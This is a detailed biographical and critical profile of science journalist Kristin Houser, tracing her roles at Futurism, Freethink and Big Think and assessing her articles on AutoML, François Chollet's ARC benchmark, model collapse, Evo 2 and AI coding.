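# Kristin Houser: career and work as a science and technology journalist

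## Early writing and the years at Futurism

Kristin Houser is an American journalist who writes about science and technology. She was a staff writer at Futurism, then worked at Freethink, a technology news site, before becoming managing editor of Big Think, an online magazine of science and ideas. She held that post in June 2026, according to Big Think's author page, *Kristin Houser*.

Little is on record about Houser's earliest work. According to her Big Think biography, she launched a music blog based in Los Angeles and wrote several animated and live-action web series, but it gives no titles or dates. No credit list or masthead has turned up that connects her to a particular blog or series. The later of two biographies at her previous employer, Freethink's *Kristin Houser*, includes the same details in nearly the same words. The earlier one, Freethink's *Kristin Houser* from her time as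 a staff writer there, mentions the web series but not the blog. The order of events is a little uncertain because the biographies list the blog, the scripts and the Futurism job in a single sentence about her work before her current post. Some of the scriptwriting could have overlapped with the journalism. Her published biographies do not mention her education.

The World Economic Forum, which runs the annual Davos meeting, republished a number of her articles and has two author pages for her. The shorter one, *Kristin Houser*, describes her as "a writer/editor and content manager". This suggests she was already doing some editorial work alongside her writing, though the page doesn't link the description to an employer.

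### Futurism

Futurism is a New York news site about emerging science and technology. Alex Klokus and Jordan Lejuwaan founded it, but accounts differ on when. Futurism's *About Us* traces the site to a 2017 grant from the Knight Foundation, which funds journalism, and to an infographic on a subreddit (a topic forum on Reddit). *Recurrent Ventures Acquires Futurism from Singularity University* (Hebert, 2021), the press release for a later sale, gives 2014 as the founding date and a single science page on Reddit as the starting point. Probably the Reddit page came first and the grant helped it grow.

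Futurism grew quickly. Forbes reported more than three million unique visitors a month in 2017. By March 2019, Singularity University (2019) was putting the audience at 10 million readers but didn't specify a period, so the two figures don't show how fast the readership rose.

Besides its news site, Futurism had a film studio, a business selling weighted blankets, and an advertising studio whose clients included Fortune 500 companies and foreign governments. Klokus had set the company an unusual goal for a news outlet: "to increase the rate of human adaptability towards the future". This background helps put the upbeat tone of some of the articles below in context, although nothing in the record shows that an advertiser or owner influenced anything Houser wrote.

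Singularity University bought Futurism, without its blanket business, on 14 March 2019. Despite its name, the buyer described itself as a learning and innovation community. Ray Kurzweil and Peter Diamandis had founded it in 2008, and it promoted what it called exponential technologies, including AI and robotics. Klokus had attended its executive programme in 2015. Futurism's new owner therefore had a stake in many of the subjects the site covered. In Futurism's *Special Announcement*, content director Foster Kamer and three colleagues addressed this by promising readers that the journalism would stay independent and that they would disclose even apparent conflicts of interest. They also advertised their new access to the university's people as a competitive advantage. Recurrent Ventures, the owner of *Popular Science*, bought the site in July 2021.

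Much of Futurism's output was short, including The Byte, which the site calls its "flash-news column". The column carried brief items on the latest developments and ran separately from the larger stories and features. It existed by the 2019 sale, since Kamer and colleagues mention readers clicking through "a Byte". They also write that in 2018 the site stopped relying on social media platforms for its audience and tried to get readers to visit its own pages every day.

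Which of these periods did Houser work through? Her biographies give no dates for the job, and her first and last Futurism bylines remain unidentified. The best substitute is the longer of the Forum's two author pages, the World Economic Forum's *Kristin Houser*, where some of the articles can be dated from their subjects:

- One is about Germany drawing 85% of its electricity from renewable sources on "Sunday 30th April", a date that fits 2017.
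- Another, about a Google AI system, was in circulation by 3 December 2017, when it reached the discussion site Slashdot.
- A third lists things that children born in 2018 will probably never experience, which points to somewhere around the turn of that year.

Houser's work from this period runs from at least spring 2017 to about the start of 2018, though she may well have started earlier and stayed much longer. The staff list on Futurism's "About Us" page, posted after the July 2021 sale, doesn't include her, so she had left by the time it went up.

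### Articles on AI and robotics

The Google article is the best documented of these pieces. It covered AutoML, a Google Brain project to automate the design of machine learning models. Google Brain was then one of Google's AI research groups. The opening line of the article's summary, preserved in Lifeboat Foundation's *Google’s Artificial Intelligence Built an AI That Outperforms Any Made*, connects the article to Houser because it matches the summary on her World Economic Forum page word for word. The match doesn't show whether she wrote the article alone. ScienceAlert, a science news site, reprinted the text and credited Futurism.

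In AutoML, one neural network designed another. A controller network proposed a design for a "child" network, the system measured the child's performance, and the controller used the result to propose a better design, repeating the process thousands of times. This is a form of reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from scores rather than from worked examples. The child in this case, NASNet, recognised objects such as people, cars and handbags. It reached 82.7% accuracy on ImageNet, a standard test of image classification, which was 1.2% better than any published result. On COCO, a test of finding objects within images, it scored 43.1%, beating the previous best by 4%. A smaller version for mobile devices beat models of similar size by 3.1%.

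These numbers came from Google's own researchers, and the article relies heavily on their blog post. *Google's Automated AI Tool Surpasses Human Experts*, published by the supercomputer-ranking site TOP500, also reports the ImageNet figures, though it drew on Google too. It adds that the original AutoML would have needed many months of training to handle datasets as large as ImageNet and COCO, so Google's engineers had to redesign it first. The Futurism article left this out, and a reader of its story about an AI building a better AI could easily miss how much human engineering that took.

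The article also has some smaller problems. It describes NASNet as recognising objects "in a video in real-time", but ImageNet and COCO are collections of still images. It calls the COCO result a gain in efficiency, although mean average precision measures accuracy. The summary at the top says the system "vastly outperforms" its rivals, which is a strong claim for a 1.2% improvement. Editors often write summaries, so Houser may not have written this one.

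The article raises the risks that a parent system might pass unwanted biases to its child, and that AutoML could produce systems faster than society can adapt, with NASNet ending up in automated surveillance before regulators catch up. These concerns are sensible, and the surveillance one is fairly specific. But the article quickly moves to reassurance with the line "Thankfully, world leaders are working fast". It cites the Partnership on AI (a group whose members included Amazon, Facebook and Apple), ethical standards proposed by an engineering institute, a new ethics group at Google's sister company DeepMind, and government work on rules against dangerous uses such as autonomous weapons.

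This is a pretty weak answer to the questions the article had just raised. It names no existing rule that would limit surveillance and no method for catching inherited bias, and two of its four examples are industry efforts. The article still concludes that the benefits should far outweigh the pitfalls, as long as humans keep control of the overall direction of AI development. Its argument depends mostly on that condition, but it doesn't explain how anyone would meet it.

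One of the other automation pieces on the World Economic Forum list reported that a Chinese factory replaced 90% of its workers with machines, after which productivity rose by 250% and defects fell by 80%. The summary gives only a before-and-after comparison at a single factory, and it's unclear what "productivity" means there. If it means output per worker, a tenth of the staff each producing 3.5 times as much would make only about 35% of what the factory used to make. If it means total output, each remaining worker was producing about 35 times as much as before. The summary also presents the change only as a gain for the factory and doesn't mention what happened to the workers who lost their jobs.

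In another article, Houser started from some experts' suggestion that autonomous systems will replace human workers and considered whether AI could replace teachers too. She also wrote a lighter piece about research into whether AI can compose music.

Houser also wrote an article arguing that a simulated world indistinguishable from the real one would require moving beyond virtual reality to "neuroreality". The Forum's list includes a Chinese-language article on the same theme, apparently a translation, which opens with the release of the Oculus Rift headset in March 2016 and treats it as the moment virtual reality arrived. The other articles on the list cover medicine and energy: lab-grown "mini-brains", a possible step towards an HIV cure, the limits of the human lifespan, and a material that harvests energy from sunlight, heat and movement at once.

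### Republication and the Colbert mention

Houser's biographies list other outlets where her work has appeared, and the list has changed over time. Her early Freethink biography lists Business Insider, NBC News and the World Economic Forum's Agenda, the Forum's article section. The Freethink version from her time as managing editor, which Big Think has kept, replaces Business Insider with RealClearDefense, a defence news site. It also changes the wording from work that "has appeared in" these outlets to articles "featured in" them, a looser phrase that could cover a link or a mention as well as a full reprint.

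The Forum's longer author page confirms the claim about the Forum. It lists twelve articles in English as well as the Chinese one, and the AutoML piece is a clear example. Searches found no matching article at NBC News, RealClearDefense or Business Insider, so the claim about those three rests on her biographies. The missing articles are little reason to doubt it, since syndicated copies often disappear or lose their bylines. The AutoML article, for example, circulated without her name. ScienceAlert credited only Futurism, and Slashdot's *Google's AI Built an AI that Outperforms Any Made By Humans* then quoted the text as ScienceAlert's.

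According to the same biographies, Stephen Colbert once talked about one of her pieces on "The Late Show", "to her delight". They don't name the article or give the date of the broadcast, and searches have not identified either. She may have written the piece at Futurism or after moving to Freethink.

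## From staff writer at Freethink to managing editor of Big Think

Houser had moved from Futurism to Freethink by about the middle of February 2020. The oldest story in her Freethink archive, *Stimulating monkeys' brains snaps them out of unconsciousness*, covers a "newly published" study. Medical Xpress' *Researchers stimulate areas vital to consciousness in monkeys' brains* (2020), a reprint of the journal publisher's press release about the study, is dated 12 February. She may have joined a little earlier, since online archives are not always complete. Her last datable Futurism article is from around the start of 2018, so she could have changed jobs at any point in the two years between.

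### Freethink's approach and its owner

Freethink covers AI, energy, biotech, space and consumer technology. Big Think Media's *Explore the collision of technology, business, & society* describes Freethink's audience as builders, tech enthusiasts and business leaders. The site produces articles, documentaries and interviews. Its main video series, Hard Reset, is about how people would design cities, schools or prisons if they started from scratch.

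Freethink differs from ordinary technology news mostly in its choice of stories. A general technology desk covers events such as product launches, data breaches and lawsuits, while Freethink tends to start with a problem and look for someone who might solve it. An older version of Big Think's *Our Mission*, stored in October 2025, explains the policy by contrasting Freethink's focus on "solutions" with media "fueled by toxic politics and negativity". This approach can bring readers promising work they would otherwise miss, but a startup can also get a feature for an idea that might work, and readers may never learn that it didn't.

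The monkey story is an early example. Freethink wrote in the subtitle that the team thinks its method "could potentially bring people out of comas". One of the researchers did tell Medical Xpress' readers that this might be possible. She also suggested that the findings could help doctors check that patients under anaesthetic are safely unconscious, which sounds like a more modest goal.

Freethink's opinion pieces go further in defending technology. Freethink's article list, archived in June 2026, includes "Technophobia has a body count", "AI doomerism isn't new", and several pieces about past scares over the Walkman, Pac-Man and artificial ice. It also has some more critical articles, such as one on how flawed training data led AI models to treat a nonsense term as real science. The list doesn't include authors' names, but the opinion pieces named here don't appear among Houser's stories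 from the same period.

Big Think Media, formerly called Freethink Media, owns both Freethink and Big Think. Its directors include the chairman and chief executive Chandler Tuttle, Dan Hayes, Kmele Foster and Nick Dunn, according to Big Think Media's *Who We Are*. Dunn is also senior vice president for media investments at Stand Together, a philanthropic network founded by the industrialist Charles Koch. That job title suggests Stand Together has invested in the company, but no source found so far gives the size of any stake or identifies the other owners.

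### About 1,800 items, then a slower pace

Houser joined Freethink just before the pandemic and was soon writing mostly about it. A Freethink archive page from about April 2020 lists ten of her stories, all about the coronavirus. Their subjects include the first approved saliva test, an antibody study involving Major League Baseball, and scientists who turned the virus's structure into music. Several cover announcements made within days of each other, so she probably wrote all ten in little more than a week.

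By June she was covering a wider range of subjects. Four of the ten stories on page 181 of her Freethink archive are about the pandemic. The others include MDMA as a treatment for post-traumatic stress, a model of early human development, a way of printing ears in mice, and a reading list on American police reform. Another Freethink page from about the same time lists a story on a gene therapy for sickle cell disease next to stories on whether police are always needed and on an Atlanta jail due to become a "center for equity". Protests over the murder of George Floyd were under way that month, and Freethink evidently wanted its science writers to look for solutions in criminal justice too.

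Page 181 also gives a rough way to work out how much she has written. The archive runs from newest to oldest with ten items to a page, so 180 pages of later stories came before it:

180 pages × 10 items = about 1,800 items

This estimate assumes that every page was full, and it counts short news briefs and long features alike. It leaves out her first four months, which would add to the total. If the 1,800 items run from June 2020 to the end of 2024, she averaged nearly eight a week. The copy of page 181 may be from before the end of 2024, in which case her average was higher.

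She didn't keep up that pace throughout. The ten newest stories in a later copy of her Freethink archive seem to span about the last three months of 2024, a bit less than one a week. They are mostly features, on whether microplastics are really destroying people's health, whether the US has reached "peak obesity", and how the aircraft company Boom is trying to bring back supersonic passenger flight. Since she wrote so few stories at the end, she must have written well above her average rate in the early years.

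Houser's other features covered electric-vehicle chargers, self-driving cars, reproductive technology and a startup attempting solar geoengineering, or cooling the planet by reflecting sunlight away. In 2025 she wrote about asteroid mining, wearable medical devices, humanoid robots for the home and fire-resistant prefabricated houses in Los Angeles. She often wrote about AI, both as a subject of its own and as a tool in stories about medicine or shipping.

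Many of these features each focus on one company. Four of the ten headlines in the late-2024 list are about Google, Flexport, Boom and a startup founded by Tracy Chou. That fits Freethink's interest in people who build things, but it also means the person explaining the technology is often the one selling it. The microplastics and obesity stories don't have that problem, at least judging by their headlines.

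### Future Explored and T-Minus

Most of her later features appeared in one of two newsletters, whose instalments also ran as articles on the site. Future Explored came out every Saturday and covered a technology's history and possible future. T-Minus, which the company describes as a monthly column and newsletter, covered space, and its articles often used a countdown or a numbered list.

Houser wrote for both Freethink and Big Think. Freethink's newsletter, *Future Explored*, lists 14 editions without naming an author. Ten match stories in two copies of her archive. The other four, including pieces on Khan Academy's AI tutor and America's housing shortage, came out in early 2025, during weeks that neither copy covers, so their absence isn't evidence that she didn't write them. She was probably the newsletter's regular writer from late 2024 until at least mid-2025, though other people may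 have written earlier editions.

Her articles for T-Minus include a countdown of the top ten space stories of 2024 and one in which experts answer ten questions about Kessler syndrome, a chain reaction of collisions that could fill Earth's orbit with debris. Her Big Think author page lists at least two more instalments, one of them about the companies and agencies building homes beyond Earth.

It is less clear whether she edited either newsletter. No credit found so far names an editor, and writing the main article is a different job from putting together the email. She may have taken on some editing after her promotion, but that is a guess.

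### Two promotions in about a year

Houser's changing biographies are the best evidence of her promotions. The dates below are when each page was archived, which can be long after the publisher last updated it.

| Copy stored | Where | Post given |
|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | Freethink author page | Staff writer |
| November 2025 | Freethink author page | Staff writer |
| December 2025 | Freethink author page | Managing editor of Freethink |
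| January 2026 | Big Think author page | Managing editor of Big Think |
| June 2026 | Big Think author page | Managing editor of Big Think |
| June 2026 | Another Big Think copy | Managing editor of Freethink |
| August 2026 | Freethink author page | Managing editor of Freethink |

The newest story in the November 2025 copy is the 2024 space countdown, even though Freethink had published several more of her articles by then. The copy must therefore reflect the site as it stood around the start of 2025. Her promotion at Freethink could have come at any time between then and December, so she was not necessarily still a staff writer in November or promoted twice in two months.

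The move to Big Think is easier to date. In October 2025, the site's mission page listed Stephen Johnson as managing editor and didn't include Houser. By May 2026, it listed Johnson as executive editor and Houser as managing editor, so she seems to have taken over his old job when he moved up. A January 2026 copy of her author page already gave her new title, but it comes from an address Big Think used for its redesign, so the public may have seen the change a little later.

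Freethink still gave Houser her old title in August 2026. She could have held both posts at once, since the two sites had the same owner, but an outdated page is the simpler explanation. The second June copy in the table is from Big Think itself and also has the old title, which shows how slowly these biographies are updated. No later change of post had turned up as of early December 2026.

Houser's current Big Think biography leaves out her nearly six years at Freethink, the longest documented part of her career. It goes straight from "prior to joining Big Think" to her time at Futurism. Whoever updated the biography seems to have replaced Freethink's name with Big Think's.

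### Freethink Media becomes Big Think Media

The company changed its name from Freethink Media to Big Think Media at about the same time as Houser changed jobs. The October 2025 copy of Big Think's mission page still listed Freethink Media as its owner. By January 2026 the corporate site, *We're reimagining media for a world defined by change*, used the new name and had a 2025 copyright line, which suggests the change came late in 2025. In March 2026 the old name was still on a copy of Freethink Media's team page and in the privacy policy for Big Think's learning service.

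This looks like a rebranding, since Foster and Dunn were on the board under both names and there is no sign of a sale. The company doesn't appear to have explained its choice of name. Audience size is one likely reason. In January, the company reported 13 million social media followers for Big Think and 2.9 million for Freethink.

What happened to Freethink is less clear. In January, Big Think Media's corporate page, *We're reimagining media for a world defined by change*, still described two publications. By May, a newer version had the heading "Our publication" and described only Big Think. On 1 December 2026, however, Freethink's *How the Kessler Syndrome can end all space exploration*, a 2022 article by Paul Ratner, was still online under the Freethink name, with the site's own menu and a link to subscribe.

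An old article doesn't show that the site is publishing new ones, though, and the newest subjects on the June 2026 article list look like those of 2025. But "The promise of longevity", the story at the top of Houser's Freethink page in August, isn't on the June list. Freethink may have published it over the summer, or it may be an older piece that the list left out. Some new material may also be going to the free edition that Freethink advertises on Substack, a newsletter platform. Freethink has probably stopped operating as a full separate publication, but the company doesn't seem to have announced a closure.

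### Work at Big Think

Big Think now organises much of its output around monthly issues, each with a single theme. An issue combines essays, interviews and visual explainers, and every third one also goes to paying members as a printed magazine. The April 2026 issue, on energy, had 11 articles and a video. A print edition shown on Big Think's membership page was about consciousness. "Made in Our Image", an issue from around the middle of 2026, dealt with the philosophies behind AI, according to the *Big Think* page in the newsletter directory Reletter.

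A managing editor would normally help plan and produce issues like these. Big Think doesn't describe Houser's duties, so her part in any particular issue is unknown.

She has published much less under her own name since the move. Eight stories appeared at the top of her Big Think author page between the January and June 2026 copies. Six match Freethink features from late 2024, which Big Think seems to have republished, and only two look new. In one, she argues that biotech once imagined as "dystopian" in novels is now improving people's lives. In the other, she covers the revival of Pasto varnish, a Colombian craft that decorates objects with thin sheets of coloured plant resin, and how such traditions can survive if people pass on the knowledge in time. The biotech story would have suited Freethink, while the varnish story is further from her usual subjects but fits Big Think, which also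 covers history and philosophy.

Big Think has kept much of Freethink's optimism. It says on its mission page that the future is something to build and that the magazine is "not a home for doomers, cynics, or know-it-alls". "Doomer" is a mocking word for someone who expects catastrophe, and people often use it for those who think advanced AI could wipe out humanity. Big Think doesn't define the word there, so it may mean a gloomy attitude more than any particular belief about AI. Even so, the line fits poorly with the promise on the same page to be "Open, not certain" and to engage with people of different perspectives. This is the publisher's position, and although Houser is on the masthead further down the page, nothing shows that she wrote the line or agrees with it.

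## Her reporting on artificial intelligence at Freethink

*LLMs are a dead end to AGI, says François Chollet*, published in Freethink's Future Explored newsletter in August 2024, is the easiest of Houser's AI articles to check against later events. It is about Chollet, a software engineer and AI researcher best known for a reasoning test called ARC, who thought the industry was taking the wrong approach. A large language model (LLM), the basis of chatbots such as ChatGPT, is an AI system that learns from large amounts of text to predict what comes next. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is, roughly, AI that could match people at most intellectual tasks.

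Houser's authorship of the article is well supported. A Freethink archive page lists it under her name, and Mind Matters (2024), a news site about natural and artificial intelligence, credits her and dates it 3 August.

### The argument against LLMs

The article opens with an invented scene set in 2030. AGI has just arrived, people are about to use it to cure diseases and reduce poverty, and a $1 million contest held in 2024 gets a little of the credit. The newsletter regularly includes scenes like this, so the date shouldn't be taken as Houser's forecast, and her section on the future is headed "Where we're going (maybe)". But the scene puts the benefits first, and Houser never asks whether the arrival of AGI could go badly.

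She defines AGI as "software with human-level intelligence" and reports that experts' predictions for its arrival range from 2029 to 2300, with some saying it will never arrive. Her definition leaves open whether a system has to perform like a person or learn like one. ARC Prize, the organisation behind Chollet's contest, defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. Chollet's argument depends on something like ARC Prize's definition, because a model that passed the bar exam after training on thousands of past papers would match a lawyer's score without learning the way a lawyer does.

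Houser introduces Chollet's argument with a short history of AI tests. For decades, many people treated the Turing test, in which a machine tries to pass as human in conversation, as the benchmark for AGI. In 2014, a chatbot posing as a teenager "passed" by cracking jokes and dodging questions. Developers moved on to exams written for people and to MMLU, a 2020 test of language models' knowledge across many subjects. But LLMs learn from text that comes mostly from the internet and probably includes many of the exam questions. Developers rarely publish their training data, so outsiders can't check.

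Houser reports indirect evidence that memorization is a factor in AI models' benchmark scores, which can fall sharply when researchers reword the problems slightly or write new ones after the models' training data ends. She is fairly convinced that it is a factor ("It sure seems to be, though"). Chollet told her that developers could pass almost all current benchmarks purely through memorization. He describes intelligence as what people use when they don't already know what to do.

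This is a good argument against the benchmarks but a weak one against LLMs. If a model was trained on the exam, its score is weak evidence of what it can do, including whether it can reason. Chollet also needs a test that models can't pass by memorization, and evidence that LLMs fail it.

ARC, which he published in 2019, is meant to be that test. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured input and output grids, and the solver has to work out the rule that turns each input into its output, such as filling every enclosed space with yellow. The solver then has to produce the output for a new input. Grids range from 1×1 to 30×30 cells, with up to ten colours. Houser writes that one or two examples establish the pattern, although the puzzle pictured in the article shows three pairs. Since each puzzle is supposed to have a new rule, remembering old answers shouldn't help much.

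According to Houser, the best AI entries in Chollet's early contests solved 20% of the puzzles. That had risen to 34% by June 2024, and an update two days after publication added a new high of 43%. She says most humans score 84%. None of these AI scores comes from an ordinary commercial LLM, because the contest ran entries offline, which excluded models that work only on their makers' servers. The article does not give the score for GPT-4o, OpenAI's leading model that summer, which would have supported the headline most. GPT-4o scored about 5%, according to a statement by Chollet that Willison (2024) reproduced in December.

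Chollet and Mike Knoop, a co-founder of the software company Zapier, launched ARC Prize in June 2024. Houser explains that developers could practise on 800 public puzzles, and the organisers then ran their systems on 100 hidden ones. A system that solved 85% would win the $500,000 grand prize, which would roll over to 2025 if none did. Winners also had to publish their code, because the organisers didn't want breakthroughs to stay secret inside large AI companies.

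The article includes no real opposing view. Houser cites two other experts, Meta's Yann LeCun and OpenAI's Sam Altman, to show that Chollet is "not alone in his skepticism", but their positions differ. LeCun called LLMs "an off-ramp, a distraction, a dead end", and the headline's key phrase seems to come from him, since it doesn't appear in any of the article's quotations from Chollet. Altman, as Houser reports it, doubted only that making LLMs bigger would be enough, which is compatible with expecting AGI to come from an LLM with something added.

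The article would have been better if it had also quoted an AI developer who thought LLMs were on the right path. That developer could have answered Chollet's claim that OpenAI "set back progress to AGI by five to 10 years", which Houser quotes from a podcast without a response. Houser never says in her own voice that LLMs are a dead end, though, and her last paragraph starts from the condition "if he and others are right".

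### What has happened to the claim since

The first serious challenge came less than five months later, in December 2024, when OpenAI's o3, a model that works through a problem at length before answering, scored 75.7% on the original ARC test. With 172 times as much computing power, it scored 87.5%. That was above the 85% threshold, although o3 had trained on ARC's public puzzles and, as a closed commercial system, couldn't win the prize. In the statement that Willison reproduced, Chollet wrote, "All intuition about AI capabilities will need to get updated for o3."

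Chollet then defended a narrower claim. In The Decoder's *François Chollet on the end of scaling*, he argues that making models bigger has run its course and has made memorized skill harder to distinguish from intelligence. He wants systems that assemble small programs to solve each new problem and keep the useful pieces in a growing library. The Decoder adds that his new research lab, Ndea, is trying to build one. In *Benchmarking Agentic Intelligence*, a talk at a workshop of the NeurIPS machine learning conference, Chollet (2025) said that large-scale pretraining, the first stage of building an LLM, when it learns from huge amounts of text, had "plateaued on true generalization". His criticism had shifted from LLMs in general to one way of improving them, which is close to what Altman had doubted in 2024.

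A harder version, ARC-AGI-2, remained difficult for AI systems for a while. Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2026) reported in *ARC Prize 2025* that the best of 1,455 teams in the 2025 contest scored only 24%. They identified the "refinement loop", in which a system repeatedly improves its solution to a single puzzle, as the year's main theme.

On 4 December 2026, ARC Prize announced that four teams had passed 85% in that year's contest (Faisal, *ARC Prize 2026*, 2026). Yi-Chia Chen led with 91.25% and won the first ARC-AGI Grand Prize, according to EconoTimes' *Chen’s ARC-AGI System Records 91.25% in Offline Puzzle Test* (2026).

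ARC-AGI-3, launched in March 2026, replaces the grids with small interactive games whose rules and goals the player must discover. Faisal notes that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% on it in one setup and 70.3% in another. The difference comes from the harness, the software around a model that controls things like what information it keeps. ARC Prize's standard harness lets a model carry forward only the notes it writes. The adapted harness also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between moves and compresses long conversations.

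The choice of harness can affect a model's score more than its reasoning effort does. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, the September report on an earlier Astra model, gives a best score of 62.7% with the standard harness. With the adapter, the same model scored 96.7% even with its reasoning effort set to "none". The standard harness is better for comparing companies' models, and ARC Prize thinks a future AGI should be able to succeed in it. But people playing these games don't forget their train of thought after every move, so the adapter arguably just removes an odd handicap. Even the lower score is a huge advance on the 7.8% that OpenAI's previous model scored in the standard setup, according to TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*.

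In September, Chollet also brought forward his expected date for AGI, saying progress was twice as fast as he had predicted, according to Pixel Magazine's *GPT-6 Astra baralha benchmarks, mas acelera previsão de AGI* (2026). He doesn't seem to think AGI has arrived. He reviewed an early version of the September report, in which ARC Prize called Astra a major milestone but wrote "we are not claiming that it is AGI". The organisation is now working on ARC-AGI-4, which is about inventing new ideas.

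The headline looks wrong about where progress would come from. OpenAI, the company Chollet accused of delaying AGI, built models that beat his tests within about two years. He has a stronger case about what a model needs to be able to do. When ARC Prize gave Astra a place to run code, it wrote its own maze solvers, planners and small software libraries for particular games, which is close to the program-building Chollet had recommended. In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, Marcus (2026), also a longtime critic of LLMs, called the model's use of symbolic representations "extraordinarily vindicating". He also complained that outsiders know little about how the system works, so it is hard to say how much of its success comes from the LLM and how much from what OpenAI has added.

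Houser couldn't have known any of this in August 2024, and Chollet's doubts were reasonable given GPT-4o's score. But the article's only update note dates from that month, so someone reading it now will see 43% given as the record and no mention of o3.

### Model collapse

Later in 2024, Houser wrote about another possible limit on LLMs. Her article, which Big Think reprinted as *“Model collapse” threatens to kill progress on generative AIs*, begins with a shortage of training data. Publishers had begun charging for their text or suing over it, and developers hoped to fill the gap with synthetic data, which other AI systems generate.

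The article is based mostly on a study that British and Canadian researchers published in *Nature* that July. They gave an LLM extra training on Wikipedia articles, then had it continue passages from them until they had as much synthetic text as they had started with. They trained the model on that text, generated a new batch, and repeated the cycle. After nine rounds, a prompt about medieval church towers produced a list of jackrabbits with different-coloured tails.

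Ilia Shumailov, one of the researchers, told Houser that the first batch of synthetic data contains mistakes, the next model learns those mistakes and adds its own, and the process repeats. He compared it to repeatedly scanning a picture, printing it and scanning the printout.

Models also lose rare things. Houser explains this with an example from Emily Wenger of Duke University: a model that has seen more golden retrievers than Petit Basset Griffon Vendéens will tend to overproduce golden retrievers. Some of the loss would happen even without that bias. Suppose one dog picture in a hundred shows the rare breed, and a developer trains the next model on 100 generated pictures. The chance that none of them shows the breed is

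0.99^100 ≈ 37%

A model trained without pictures of the breed won't generate any, so the breed is also missing from every later batch. Real training sets are far larger than 100 pictures, but they also contain many things much rarer than one in a hundred.

Houser overstates the experiment's practical implications when she writes that training on "any amount" of synthetic data could make a model more likely to produce biased or flawed content. The effect depends heavily on the mix of real and synthetic data. In earlier work by Shumailov's team, keeping even 10% real data greatly slowed the decline, according to *Synthetic Data Distorts Models*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI. The article calls collapse "not a near-term risk". Aaron Snoswell, of Queensland University of Technology's generative AI lab, argues that most studies replace human data with synthetic data, but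 in practice the two will probably accumulate together.

Other coverage explains the mechanism more like Houser does and is more careful about when it applies. Communications of the ACM's *The Collapse of GPT* ties the failures to "indiscriminate" use of generated data. It also supports what Shumailov told Houser, that the problem extends beyond LLMs to image generators and some simpler statistical models. Science News' *Here's why turning to AI to train future AIs* likewise describes the danger for models that train only on their own responses.

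Her section on remedies is short but sensible. Detection tools and mandatory labels could keep some, but not all, AI content out of training sets, and developers would still need more data. People or other AI systems could check synthetic data before anyone trains on it, but that costs money. She leaves out the simplest remedy, which is to keep the human data and add synthetic data to it.

The headline has aged badly. Generative AI kept improving even as AI-written text spread across the web, as the ARC scores show. The mechanism is real, but it is a much greater threat to developers who train models carelessly than to the field as a whole. An editor may well have written the headline. The summary on Freethink's article list is milder, warning of a possible "ceiling" on improvement, and Houser ends by saying that no one knows the answer for sure.

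### Virtual scientists, genomes and coding

Houser's feature on the "Virtual Lab" is about AIs and people doing research together. James Zou and colleagues at Stanford Medicine built it as a team of AI "scientists" under an AI lab head. Stanford University (2025) reported that the team generated ideas for a better COVID-19 vaccine within days. A vaccine based on those ideas would still need years of testing.

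Freethink's *Arc Institute’s new AI can read and write the code of life* is a more detailed article about Evo 2, which the Arc Institute released in February 2025. The institute is a nonprofit research organisation unrelated to Chollet's test. Evo 2 was trained on 9.3 trillion DNA letters from nearly 130,000 species, and it does for DNA roughly what an LLM does for text. Houser's main claim is that tools like this could take biology from deciphering genomes to rewriting them. As evidence, she reports that Evo 2's predictions matched lab results for about 90% of variants in BRCA1, a gene linked to breast cancer, without special training on that gene.

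She also reports some of the model's limits. It came second at judging mutations in the protein-coding parts of the gene, and its bacterial and yeast sequences were less realistic than its mitochondrial ones. Her main source is Patrick Hsu, who runs the institute and, according to Arc Institute's *AI can now model and design the genetic code*, is a senior author of the Evo 2 paper. Her other source is Sudarshan Pinglay, a Seattle researcher who already uses the model and hopes it will "break the shackles of evolution".

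The article's biggest gap is that it never mentions misuse. Houser tells readers that anyone can download a model that writes DNA, which raises the obvious question of whether someone could use it to help design a dangerous virus. Even a sentence on what the developers had done to prevent that would have helped.

Freethink's *Has AI made "learn to code" obsolete?*, from 2025, gives far more space to harm. It has no byline, but it appeared in the Future Explored series when Houser was probably the regular writer. The article takes its answer from Thomas Dohmke, then chief executive of GitHub, who says that coding is still worth learning but will increasingly mean telling an AI what to build. GitHub sells Copilot, an AI coding assistant, so Dohmke had a commercial interest in that answer. The other sources are mostly technology executives predicting how much code AI will write, and none is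 a junior programmer or labour economist.

Even so, Houser disputes Dohmke's comparison with earlier changes in programming. She writes that those changes gave people years or decades to retrain, while this one is faster and affects the whole process of making software. She also warns that entry-level jobs will be harder to get. She cites an official forecast that jobs for "computer programmers" will fall by 10%, or more than 13,000, by 2033, but those numbers imply only about 130,000 programmers in total, so the forecast covers a narrow occupation and leaves out most people who write software.

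### How she treats AI risk

None of Houser's Freethink articles found so far is mainly about AI safety, autonomous weapons, deepfakes, AI regulation or the risk of human extinction. This is weak evidence about what she covered, because she wrote roughly 1,800 items for the site and most of their titles are unknown. Her model collapse article briefly mentions regulation as a way to get AI content labelled. Her earlier Futurism article on AutoML briefly raised surveillance and autonomous weapons.

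Her own stated views are modest. She thinks leaked test questions probably inflate AI scores, that the chatbots of 2024 didn't "seem very intelligent", and that a test for general intelligence "could be hugely valuable". She doesn't say in these articles when she expects AGI or whether she thinks it would be dangerous.

The four Freethink articles discussed in detail here, on Chollet, model collapse, Evo 2 and coding, cover AI's promise much more than its risks. Houser is willing to be sceptical, but mostly about whether the technology will work. Bad benchmarks and bad training data, for example, are problems for the people building AI. She writes much less about what could happen to everyone else if they succeed. The main exception is the passage on programmers' jobs, which is in the article whose authorship is least certain.
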